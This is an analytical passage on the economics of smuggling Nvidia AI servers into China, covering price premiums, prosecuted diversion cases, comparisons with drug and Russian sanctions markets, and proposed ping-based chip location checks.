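The servers stranded outside China make it possible to distinguish the two explanations. If smugglers compete and can move as many servers as they like, a one-dollar fall in the Malaysian price should lower the Shenzhen price by at least a dollar, because smugglers pay less both for the servers they sell and to replace any they lose. If the number that can cross is fixed, a lower price in Malaysia doesn't change the price in Shenzhen and only increases the profit of whoever can still move servers.

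So far, the evidence suggests that capacity is limited. Chinese quotes rose from $2.8 million to at least $3 million while thousands of machines came up for sale elsewhere. But the rule was less than a week old when the Post published its prices, and in September sellers quoted four to eight weeks for delivery of a server bought in advance, so the stranded machines could hardly have reached Shenzhen by then. If the Chinese price stays at $3 million into the new year while stock sits unsold in Malaysia, the evidence for a capacity limit will be much stronger.

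That test works only while the surplus lasts. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that demand far exceeded supply, so buyers elsewhere may soon take the unwanted servers. Owners may also hold their machines until February in case they get a licence to keep their Chinese customers.

The halt in shipments may also have removed a lot of capacity, judging by how much hardware crossed earlier in 2026. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public statistics for the year. At $400,000 each, that would be about 27,500 machines. The number of diverted machines was probably smaller, because not all were AI servers and some of the cargo may have been legal. China recorded 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reported shipping to China. Part of this gap is normal, because China records where goods were made and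 Taiwan records where it sent them, but the gap implies that most of these servers arrived through other countries. If Malaysia, Thailand and their neighbours stop receiving new machines, smugglers will have to find them elsewhere.

### Buying in Europe

By December smugglers had started looking for chips in Europe, TechSpot reported. They could move only smaller loads, and the routes were less reliable than those through Southeast Asia.

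This is better evidence than the Shenzhen price that diversion costs have risen. Smugglers had no reason to choose longer and worse routes while the old ones worked, so the old ones must have closed or become more dangerous. Smaller loads also raise the handling cost per server. If a front company and its paperwork cost $300,000, they add $3,000 per server to a consignment of 100 and $60,000 per server to a consignment of five. Unreliable routes also mean more lost hardware. If a server is bought for $770,000, an increase in losses from 5 to 25 percent adds about $225,000 to the cost of each one that arrives.

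Together these assumed increases total less than $300,000, while the border gap grew by well over $1 million between June and November. Higher payments for the risk of prison could explain some of the difference. The rest would be scarcity rent earned by anyone who still had servers to sell.

Gaming cards became more expensive too. The price of an RTX 5090 rose 150 percent in five months, from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $3,000 to $7,500), nearly as much as the B300 server's 175 percent rise between June and late November. The card's American launch price was $1,999, though shops have often charged more. Stricter checks on server shipments to Malaysia should have little effect on the cost of smuggling an RTX 5090 into China, because European shops sell the card to anybody and it fits in a suitcase. The price more likely rose because buyers who could no longer afford a server or rent one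 abroad were bidding for whatever cards they could get.

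## What smugglers spent and earned in prosecuted cases

Criminal cases provide evidence of diversion costs that doesn't depend on asking prices for servers in Shenzhen. American prosecutors have described who ordered the hardware, how much of it got through and where the money came from. They say much less about profit, which they don't need to prove to convict a smuggler. Many of their figures are still allegations.

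### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, while posing as the final user. The department gives a figure for the diversion itself only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it says at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

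The purchasing company, a logistics firm that repacked the machines, and several brokers stood between the manufacturer and the Chinese customers. In December 2026 prosecutors also named a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleged that the group diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who was ordering, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

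The new indictment also affects the estimates of how many chips reached China. Epoch AI's list of known diversions includes Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, which together account for most of the computing power on the list. If some of the Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed, the list may count some chips twice.

Neither announcement mentions a commission or a markup, but the recorded price premiums allow a rough estimate of the markup. If the $510 million of hardware were all B200 servers bought at the American price, selling it at the mid-May premium of at least 85 percent would have brought in at least $433 million more than it cost. At the July premium of 50 percent, the difference would have been $255 million. However, some of the servers held older chips, and nobody has said how the people involved divided the money.

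The hardware was also fairly safe once it had left the manufacturer. When the company's auditors and American officials came to inspect the servers, the defendants allegedly showed them replicas, because the real machines were already in China. Thousands of replicas and the warehouses to hold them cost much less than losing the servers would have. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment, describes more trouble at the start of the route, where Supermicro's compliance staff held some shipments and Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted.

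The three original defendants each faced up to 30 years in prison on the March charges. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including obstruction of justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial; Chang and Shao remain at large. Supermicro is not a defendant.

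### Who put up the money

Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors announced in December 2025, produced a conviction and a better record of payments. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The total was more than 7,000 chips, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

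Hao Global could not have paid for the chips itself. KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in Texas, quoted the local US attorney calling it "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources." More than $50 million was wired from China to help fund the purchases, some of it from a logistics company in Hong Kong. According to court papers described in Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, Hsu ordered $160.8 million of chips from a supplier in North Carolina and paid $53 million.

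Hsu's margin can't be calculated from the two payment figures because they are too close together and too imprecise. A 10 percent fee on $53 million, for example, would have required about $58 million from China, which also fits the description "more than $50 million." Customers may also have paid him through other accounts. The figures do show that the Chinese side financed most of the hardware, so a seized shipment probably cost the people who sent the money more than it cost Hsu.

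Advance payment complicates the cost formula, which assumes that the seller buys the servers and recovers his losses through the price. A buyer who pays in advance bears some of the risk of loss, so he may pay a lower price per server and still spend more for each one that arrives. Prices for stock already in Shenzhen should include the cost of earlier losses, but prices for prepaid orders may not.

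Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the export violations. He agreed to cooperate, and a judge was due to sentence him in February 2026. Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, over separate dealings with the Hong Kong logistics company.

A smaller case in Florida follows the same financial pattern. In *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses four people of exporting 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly bought the chips from an Alabama electronics company through a Tampa company registered as a property business. The group received over $3.89 million from China. If all of it was for the A100s, the price was about $9,700 a chip. That is close to the usual $10,000 and would leave little profit, but A100s were four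 years old by then and the group may have bought them for less. Each of the four faces up to 20 years in prison for each export violation.

Singapore has prosecuted a similar trade as fraud. In February 2025 it charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the servers, and prosecutors later linked the case to transactions worth $390 million. The charge carries up to 20 years in prison, so a front company's owner can face a long sentence even where American export rules are not local law.

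### What the front companies paid and what they could charge

The clearest evidence of a purchase price comes from the case of Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company EarthMade Computer. Prosecutors accuse Lui of sending more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each.

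Nvidia's official price for an H100 server was then $280,000 to $300,000. If these were H100 servers, the supplier charged the normal price, and any premium Chinese buyers paid went to people further along the route. At the September 2024 price in China of $350,000 per server, the 27 machines would have sold for about $1.9 million more than they cost. At the peak price of about $448,000, reached after October 2023, the difference would have been $4.5 million. Freight, tax and fees would have come out of that difference.

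In March 2024, Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive from New York and an alleged smuggler, drafted a message to recruit partners for sales to China. He called it "a lucrative business right now – millions of dollars in profits per order," according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. The message was a sales pitch, though, and the orders that prosecutors describe in his case had failed or would soon fail.

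The group's largest order was for 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, at about $170 million. A partner paid over $20 million up front. The supplier and the chipmaker then asked questions about the supposed customer in Thailand, and the sale never went through. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed. Kelly and his two partners were charged in March 2026 and are presumed innocent.

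The smugglers lost no hardware in those failures, because the servers never left the supplier. The failures kept up to 1,100 controlled servers out of the grey market, or 8,800 chips if each server held eight. Checks like these raise the scarcity rent but not the diversion cost.

| Case | Money reported | Known intermediaries | Stated markup or fee | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers bought | purchasing company, logistics firm, brokers, Shao's companies | none | one guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two at large |
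| Gatekeeper (Hsu) | $160.8 million ordered, $53 million paid | Hao Global, Hong Kong logistics company | none | guilty plea |
| Florida | over $3.89 million received | Tampa company, Alabama supplier | none | charged in November 2025 |
| EarthMade | over $176 million received | EarthMade, two Malaysian shipping companies | none | charged in September 2026 |
| Kelly and partners | $170 million order, over $20 million paid | two Thai companies named as buyers | "millions of dollars in profits per order" | charged in March 2026 |

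### An early estimate of handling costs

Before any of these cases came to court, Grunewald and Aird (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated the extra cost of two ways of smuggling chips in *AI chip smuggling into China*. It would be about $4,700 a chip if smugglers used many shell companies to place small orders, and about $580 if they set up a few real cloud companies that ordered in bulk.

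Wages and offices make up most of the cost of the shell-company route. Grunewald and Aird assumed one to four workers per country and two to ten coordinators in China, with an average salary of $32,000. They added $76,000 a year per country for offices, lawyers and administration. Shipping came to about 20 cents a chip. The cloud route needs more staff and some real equipment, but spreads the cost over far more chips.

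For a server with eight chips, the two estimates come to $37,600 and $4,640. This report's worked examples use $30,000 for handling, which is within that range. But the 95 percent interval for the shell-company route runs from $93 to $410,000 a chip, and Grunewald and Aird say they based most of the inputs on intuition.

The shell-company estimate covers only h in the cost formula, so it also leaves out seizures and any payment for the risk of prison. The ordinary salaries it assumes may be too low for people who know what they are shipping, although the courier who carried two B300 servers from Japan was willing to accept 10,000 yuan. Even at ten times the estimate, handling would cost $376,000 a server, about one-eighth of a $3 million price.

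### Penalties compared with the trade

Fines have added little to these costs so far. Gerut (2026) reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the Commerce Department announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology that went to China illegally in the twelve months to May 2026. Most of that came from two cases that did not involve smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, accounted for $252 million, and Cadence, which supplies chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million because its employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university.

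Those two cases make up 83 percent of the $420 million total, and the rest comes to about $73 million. Chinese universities paid an average of $30,400 per restricted chip. At that price, the 280,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 would have been worth about $8.5 billion. The $420 million is 5 percent of that, and the $73 million is less than 1 percent.

The comparison is a little unfair to the authorities, since investigations take years and many of the people who moved chips in 2025 have not yet been to court. The total also leaves out prison. Still, fines will probably never matter much to the typical front company. Applied Materials could afford to pay twice the value of the equipment it had shipped. Hao Global faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain, but a shell company with no assets cannot pay such a fine. Confiscation and prison are the punishments that could plausibly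 raise the price of a smuggled server.

### What is left of $3 million

Rearranging the cost formula gives the amount that remains after a seller has paid for hardware, handling and lost shipments:

r = P − (w + h)/(1 − s)

When servers are scarce, the difference between a smuggled server's price and the cost per delivered server includes scarcity rent as well as payment for risk. If purchase and handling cost $580,000 per server and smugglers lose half of their shipments, each delivered server costs them $1.16 million. At the November 2026 price of $3 million, that leaves $1.84 million.

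| Share of shipments lost | Left of $3 million if purchase and handling cost $580,000 | Left if they cost $1.23 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.39 million | $1.71 million |
| 25% | $2.23 million | $1.36 million |
| 50% | $1.84 million | $0.54 million |
| 75% | $0.68 million | nothing |

The last column applies to a smuggler who bought from a reseller at $1.2 million, the highest public listing. He has much less left, but the reseller has already collected part of the premium created by the shortage.

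The assumption that smugglers lose half their goods is high, because that is roughly the share they lost in operations that federal agents broke up. In the Florida case, agents stopped two of four exports. Those two involved ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. If each supercomputer held eight chips, and H100s and H200s cost about $35,000 each, the stopped hardware was worth about $4.6 million, compared with $4 million for the 400 A100s that got through. In Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors estimated that about $50 million of chips reached China. Agents seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, including over $30 million of equipment from warehouses in New Jersey. That implies losses of roughly 40 to 50 percent by value, or less if Gong's group had made uncounted earlier deliveries. The Supermicro group seems to have lost very little before its members were arrested.

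The portion of the $1.84 million that could be payment for risk depends on how many servers that payment is spread across. If everybody charged in a scheme were certain to serve the maximum sentence and wanted $1 million for each year in prison, the four people in the Supermicro case would want $120 million in total. This assumes that Shao faces the same 30-year maximum as the others. The $510 million of hardware diverted in the spring of 2025 was about 1,680 servers at the American B200 price, so the payment would be $71,000 a server. If each defendant wanted $10 million a year, which may be more realistic for a wealthy executive, it would be $714,000 a server.

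If Hsu alone wanted $1 million for each of 15 years in prison, that would come to about $55,000 a server over the equivalent of about 270 delivered servers. The four people in the Florida group, with one 20-year term each, would want $80 million. They delivered only enough chips for 50 servers, so that is $1.6 million a server. This assumes they are certain to get the maximum sentence. If each had a 10 percent chance of a five-year sentence, the group would want $40,000 a server.

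Risk could add most to the price when smugglers move small loads, and those who buy in Europe have had to accept smaller loads. Four people who each face a 10 percent chance of five years in prison would need $20,000 per server to compensate for that risk if they moved 100 servers, and $400,000 per server if they could move only five.

Past prices provide a check on these assumptions. In late 2025 a B300 server sold for about $71,000 more in China than in the United States, and that premium had to cover freight, brokers and lost shipments as well as risk. The maximum sentence for an export violation was already 20 years. If the size of a typical scheme and the expected sentence haven't changed, the payment for risk can rise only if smugglers think they are more likely to go to prison. For that payment to reach $1.84 million, they must have put the chance of prison below 4 percent in late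 2025 and near 100 percent now. With the Financial Times's lower American price, the earlier chance could have been as high as 9 percent.

Vendors offer servers to visitors in Shenzhen, which makes both beliefs about the present implausible. Smugglers may well have been paid a few hundred thousand dollars a server for the risk, particularly on small consignments. Even then, a smuggler who bought at the manufacturer's price would earn more than $1 million in scarcity rent on a server that actually sold for $3 million.

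### Smugglers who were deterred or never caught

The few smugglers who have been prosecuted are a poor sample of everyone who smuggles chips, and an even worse sample of everyone who considered it. Smugglers who have never been caught probably lose fewer shipments than those who were prosecuted, so the cases are more likely to overstate an active seller's costs than to understate them.

The cases also overrepresent smugglers based in the United States. Grunewald and Aird had thought American front companies were an unpromising way to buy chips, because American customs officers, suppliers and investigators are better placed to notice. Hsu, Lui and the Florida group all allegedly bought through American companies anyway. Investigators may have found them for the reasons Grunewald and Aird gave, and a front company in Malaysia may have run a much smaller risk of being caught until the November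 rule.

A harder problem is that prosecuted cases leave out people who were deterred. In a competitive market, the price must be high enough to attract the most reluctant seller needed to meet demand, and he may fear prison much more than Hsu did. If replacing a closed route means recruiting a cautious executive who wants $1.84 million a server, then that is the cost of getting one more server to China. Bolder smugglers would earn a large profit at that price, and their case files would understate this cost. Enforcement would deserve credit for the high price even though most of the smugglers receiving it would have accepted less.

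This is possible, but the sums make it doubtful. At a profit of $1.84 million a server after hardware, handling and lost shipments, someone who could divert 100 servers would earn $184 million. The examples of Sun, Hsu and the would-be brokers in Shenzhen suggest that people will take part in the trade for far less, but few of them can order 100 servers from a manufacturer. The Supermicro defendants allegedly could, and the nine people indicted in Taiwan in August include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

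Deterrence probably matters most among employees like these. There are few of them, they have well-paid careers to lose, and each one who refuses can keep hundreds of servers out of the grey market. Arresting one may do more to limit supply than arresting dozens of brokers. It would also increase the profits of any colleague still willing to help.

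## How prices responded to enforcement in drug markets and in Russian trade

Price data on smuggled AI chips cover less than four years and are mostly quoted prices. Economists who study illegal drugs have decades of prices from completed purchases, which they can compare with arrests and prison sentences. Since 2022, customs statistics have recorded what Russia pays for goods that Western countries no longer sell it. Tougher enforcement has sometimes raised prices sharply in these markets, but more often the effect has been small or short-lived.

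### Cocaine prices and prison

The number of people in American prisons mainly for drug crimes rose from about 24,000 in 1980 to nearly 400,000 in 2000 (Kuziemko and Levitt, 2004, *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*). Drug prices fell, although they should have risen if dealers pass the cost of risk on to customers, as Reuter and Kleiman's theory holds. Caulkins and Reuter think a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was plausibly more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet the price, adjusted for purity, was only a quarter as high. Heroin also became much cheaper.

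Weaker demand can't explain most of the fall, because cocaine prices dropped fastest in the 1980s, when consumption was growing. Supply must have expanded, perhaps because traffickers became more efficient. Prices might have fallen even further if fewer dealers had gone to prison, but a national trend can't show whether they would have.

Kuziemko and Levitt therefore compared states. They used the Drug Enforcement Administration's records of undercover purchases, which include more than 2,000 cocaine buys in a typical year, to estimate the price of a pure gram in each state and year. They then fitted an equation of this form:

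price = b × certainty + c × severity + controls + state effect + year effect

Certainty is the number of drug arrests per resident, and severity is the share of those arrests that end in a prison sentence. The state effect removes permanent differences between states, such as Florida and Ohio. The year effect removes anything that changed prices nationwide, such as cheaper production in Colombia. The coefficients b and c show whether prices rose more, or fell less, in states that toughened punishment more.

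Between 1985 and 1996 drug arrests rose from 460 to 600 per 100,000 residents, and the share that led to prison rose from 2.6 to 6.1 percent. Together these changes roughly tripled the number of people sent to prison per resident. Kuziemko and Levitt estimate that the changes made cocaine 5 to 15 percent more expensive than it would otherwise have been.

Even that modest effect is uncertain. Most of it comes from arrests, which also increase when more people deal drugs, and the estimates for the severity of punishment were never statistically significant. The purchase records contain so many errors that Kuziemko and Levitt dropped the highest and lowest 5 percent of prices in each year, and the results were nonsensical when they left those prices in.

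Pollack and Reuter reviewed the research a decade later. According to their abstract, reproduced in IDPC's *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (2014), prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but there is little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further. They found few studies, all with serious problems, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Better studies have become harder to do because, as Midgette and Reuter (2024) point out, researchers have since lost access to the undercover purchase records.

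### The methamphetamine shock of 1995

Methamphetamine is the clearest case of enforcement raising a price. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price tripled and purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. But the price returned to its old level within months.

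The fall in purity shows how a quoted price can mislead. A buyer who pays the same for a gram of powder at 20 percent purity as at 90 percent pays four and a half times as much for the drug itself. Quotes for smuggled chips are similarly misleading when sellers pass off refurbished cards as new.

The 1995 action was so effective partly because traffickers depended on an ingredient that legal factories made. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, citing an investigation by The Oregonian, contrasts this with cocaine and marijuana, whose producers need no such supplier. The Oregonian found that the authorities interrupted the flow of chemicals again in 1998–99 and that the price rose again.

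Later laws that made it harder to buy cold medicines containing the precursors had much less effect on prices. They mainly hit small local laboratories. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that state restrictions cut the number of laboratories by 36 percent. D'Este found a decline of 37 percent but only a brief spike in prices. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter law that required a prescription and found no effect on prices. They suggest that production may have moved out of state. The number of laboratories closed is therefore a poor measure of the effect on prices, and the same may be true of the number of brokers arrested in the chip trade.

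### When a higher price means less use

Even a large price increase may not reduce use much. In Becker, Murphy and Grossman's model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, d, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1 percent. For small price increases, sellers' revenue (price times quantity) changes by about (1 − d) percent for each 1 percent rise in price, so it increases if d is below 1.

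Kuziemko and Levitt cite estimates for hard drugs that range from 0.2 to 1.8. If the price doubles and d stays constant, the quantity sold falls to 2⁻ᵈ times its old level:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in quantity if the price doubles | Change in sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −13% | +74% |
| 1.0 | −50% | none |
| 1.8 | −71% | −43% |

At the low end, where demand responds little to price, customers buy nearly as much as before and sellers take in far more money. If sellers compete, that money covers their costs, including hiding from the police and compensation for risk. Becker and colleagues conclude that enforcement is an especially expensive way to reduce consumption in this case.

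No good estimate of d exists for smuggled chips. It should be higher when buyers have alternatives, such as licensed chips or rented servers in Malaysia, because they can switch to them when smugglers raise prices. The November 2026 rule restricted foreign rentals, which probably made buyers less sensitive to the price of smuggled servers. A premium of several hundred percent could then reduce purchases less than it would have a year earlier.

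Officials sometimes assume a value for d without saying so. Charter97 (2025) quotes a senior Western official as saying that when a product's price rises 80 percent, Russia can afford only a little more than half as much of it. That is right if Russia's budget for the product is fixed, which means an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.2, Russia would buy 11 percent less and spend 60 percent more. The elasticity for a government that needs weapons parts in wartime is probably closer to 0.2.

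### What Russia pays China

The official was commenting on research by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, which uses customs records. Statistics offices publish the total value and quantity of exports for each product code, destination and period, and dividing value by quantity gives a unit value. For instance, Chinese exports of ball bearings to Russia rose 76 percent in value between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell 13 percent (Ma 2025, *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*), so the unit value roughly doubled (1.76/0.87).

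*From Sanctions to Price Surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) compared sanctioned goods with other goods, and exports to Russia with exports to other destinations, before and after the 2022 invasion. The median price of sanctioned products that China sold to Russia rose 87 percent between 2021 and 2024. Prices of similar Chinese goods shipped elsewhere rose 9 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), so Russia's prices rose about 72 percent relative to those of China's other customers. Ma, however, describes the 9 percent as the increase for goods from other countries.

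Unit values have advantages over traders' quotes. They come from shipments that customs officers recorded, and they are available for the years before sanctions as well as after. Researchers can also compare them with prices to other destinations, which helps them distinguish the effect of sanctions from a worldwide shortage of bearings.

Unit values are an imperfect measure of prices. Simola (2023), in *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, notes that quantities are often recorded in kilograms, a poor measure for machinery, and that one product code can cover very different goods. If Russian buyers switch from cheap bearings to precision ones, the unit value rises even if no seller changes a price. False invoices would also distort unit values. Simola also couldn't tell whether Chinese firms were charging more for their own products or adding a markup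 to European products they resold.

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) came closer to separating costs from profit by comparing the value that Russian customs recorded on arrival, which includes freight and insurance, with the value the exporting country recorded, which does not. For strategic goods from countries that had not joined the sanctions, the price on arrival rose 122 percent. The exporters' price rose 45 percent, and the ratio of the two values rose 53 percent (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22). More than half of the increase, measured in logarithms, therefore arose between the two customs declarations. Some of that may be a middleman's margin rather than freight.

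Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the price increase for Russian imports as a whole to higher profit margins. Western competitors had left, so the remaining suppliers could charge more. This scarcity rent required no smuggling, since a Chinese firm that sells its own bearings to Russia is not evading export controls.

Western goods that reached Russia through third countries are a closer parallel to diverted chips. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that exporters in countries such as Armenia and Turkey raised their prices to Russian buyers by only about 5 percent for products they appeared to be re-exporting, compared with 27 percent for their other products. The estimate for re-exported strategic goods is 58 percent, but it is so imprecise that prices could have fallen slightly or risen to well over double.

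The size of the premium depends on the reference price here as much as it does for chips. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. In 2025 Russia paid Chinese suppliers about 300 percent more for these goods than China's other customers did. Measured across all suppliers and against world prices, Russia's premium was below 50 percent for most of the war. China sells cheaply to most customers, so a price can be far above the normal Chinese price but only moderately above the world average. If Chinese firms usually charge $10 for a part that costs $27 on average worldwide, and charge Russia $40, the premium is 300 percent over the usual Chinese price and 48 percent over the world average.

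The premium also did not follow enforcement closely. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate increase in the premium. The premium had doubled earlier that year, as China began to sell Russia much more. Russia already paid extra in 2021, before most of the controls existed. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no causal claims, but the pattern fits a buyer losing its alternatives better than it fits evasion becoming more expensive.

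Researchers disagree even about quantities. Risinger and Hilgenstock report that the total value of these imports fell by more than half for an extended period. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that other suppliers had fully replaced the lost Western volume for 73 percent of strategic products. Both findings can be true, because the 73 percent counts products regardless of their value and the two studies use different trade data. Still, economists with millions of customs records haven't been able to settle how much Russia's supply shrank, so a few price quotes from Shenzhen won't show how much the supply of chips has shrunk.

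### What carries over to chips

In drug markets, the ban itself causes most of the price increase, and extra enforcement adds little. Chips seem to be different because a ban doesn't make them much harder to produce or resell. Drug producers have to hide, and dealers dilute and package their product by hand because owning the machinery would be risky. Nvidia's suppliers make chips openly and at full scale, and Chinese owners can resell them legally. A ban with light enforcement therefore added little to the price of chips, as the B300 premium of about 14 percent in late 2025 suggests. Extra enforcement may be able to raise chip prices more than it raised cocaine prices.

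Chip smugglers depend on one main maker, much as the methamphetamine trade did in 1995. Every B300 originates with Nvidia, so action close to the manufacturer should affect the price more than raids on brokers. But methamphetamine producers recovered within months, and chip smugglers can use new front companies and buy in new countries, even without another manufacturer. The B300 price was still rising eight months after the Supermicro charges, but demand was growing so quickly that the rise isn't good evidence of a more lasting loss of supply.

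Border enforcement should also affect the final price more directly for servers than for drugs. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram on arrival in Texas and $500,000 on the street in Chicago. If interdiction raises the import price by 50 percent and dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises 5 percent. If dealers' costs grow in proportion to the drug's value, the street price rises 50 percent. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either assumption. A data centre buys a server whole, with no such retail chain, so if smugglers compete, an extra $25,000 at the border adds about $25,000 to the final price.

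Chips are also durable, whereas users consume drugs almost at once. Stopping new shipments leaves existing servers running, so prices can rise sharply while China's total computing power changes slowly. Delays also matter more for chips. A server that loses its value evenly over four years loses about 4 percent in two months, or $23,000 on a $550,000 machine. Enforcement that delays deliveries can hurt Chinese developers, who get each generation of chips later, even if the price of a server on the day it arrives doesn't change.

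Price data are less reliable when a market has few buyers. A few strange prices have little effect on an average of thousands of undercover drug purchases, but one order for several thousand servers can move the whole market for smuggled chips, and its price may never become public. Large buyers may pay less than the small customers whom brokers and reporters meet, or more if they need secrecy.

Applying Korhonen and Simola's design to Nvidia chips would still improve on the existing evidence. A researcher could track the prices of controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia products in both China and Singapore, and check whether the controlled ones became relatively more expensive in China after a prosecution. This would remove the effect of worldwide demand and much of the effect of growing Chinese demand. Customs data alone probably aren't enough for this comparison, because the product codes combine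 AI servers with ordinary ones and smugglers have reasons to misdescribe their cargo.

### The comparison with heroin

*The U.S. Charged a Supermicro Co-Founder*, an online article from Live in the Future, makes the popular argument that a low premium on chips proves weak enforcement, since heroin and cocaine carry far higher premiums. It calls a 50 percent premium on H100 servers "strikingly low" and notes that heroin sells on the street for 50 to 100 times what farmers receive.

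Percentage premiums on drugs and chips aren't comparable, because drugs are so cheap to produce. Caulkins and Reuter put the price of a kilogram of cocaine at less than $1,500 on leaving Colombia and about $15,000 in Miami. Shipping a kilogram of legal goods would cost under $50, so nearly all of the $13,500 difference comes from prohibition, and it amounts to a premium of at least 900 percent. The same $13,500 would be a premium of less than 5 percent on a $290,000 H100 server, where a 50 percent premium is $145,000.

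The heroin figure also covers every stage from farm to street, while the chip figure covers only wholesale trade in a finished product. Much of the drug markup has little to do with the police. In Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown of cocaine's retail price in 1990, compensation for the risk of violence made up 33 percent and retail labour 13 percent. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent, and seizures of drugs and assets another 8 to 11 percent. Prison and seizures therefore accounted for about a third of the price, though some of the 12 percent for importing was also payment for risk. A 50 percent premium is a third of what a buyer pays for a smuggled server. Enforcement could therefore account for as large a share of the price of smuggled chips as it did of cocaine, although part of the server premium is freight and profit.

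Live in the Future adds that premiums would be 100 to 200 percent or higher if enforcement were severely restricting supply. The H100 price it used dates from mid-2024. The B300 premium passed 100 percent in June 2026 and 400 percent in November, so by this test enforcement went from weak to extremely strong in about a year. Over the same period, demand also rose sharply and Chinese customs officers held up legal chips.

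The conclusion about 2024 may still be right, but because of the premium in dollars rather than as a percentage. At the article's price of about $420,000, an H100 server sold for $120,000 to $140,000 more than the official price. By September 2024 the gap was at most $70,000, which had to cover all of the smugglers' costs and compensate them for their risk.

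## Proposals to check where a chip is

American enforcement has relied on supplier checks, inspections and prosecutions, which all depend on people finding out where the hardware went. In the Supermicro case, inspectors allegedly looked at replicas while the real servers were in China. A location check would use evidence from the chip itself, which a replica can't supply. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that such checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also says the checks have significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention.

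### Measuring distance by delay

CSET compared the available methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It preferred a "ping-based" check, backed by physical inspections when something looks wrong, over inventory software, video inspections and mailing chips back for examination.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature. The server confirms that the signature came from that chip and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

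The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × (t − p)/2

Here d is the distance, v is the speed of the signal, t is the measured delay and p is the time the chip needs to sign. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 150 kilometres.

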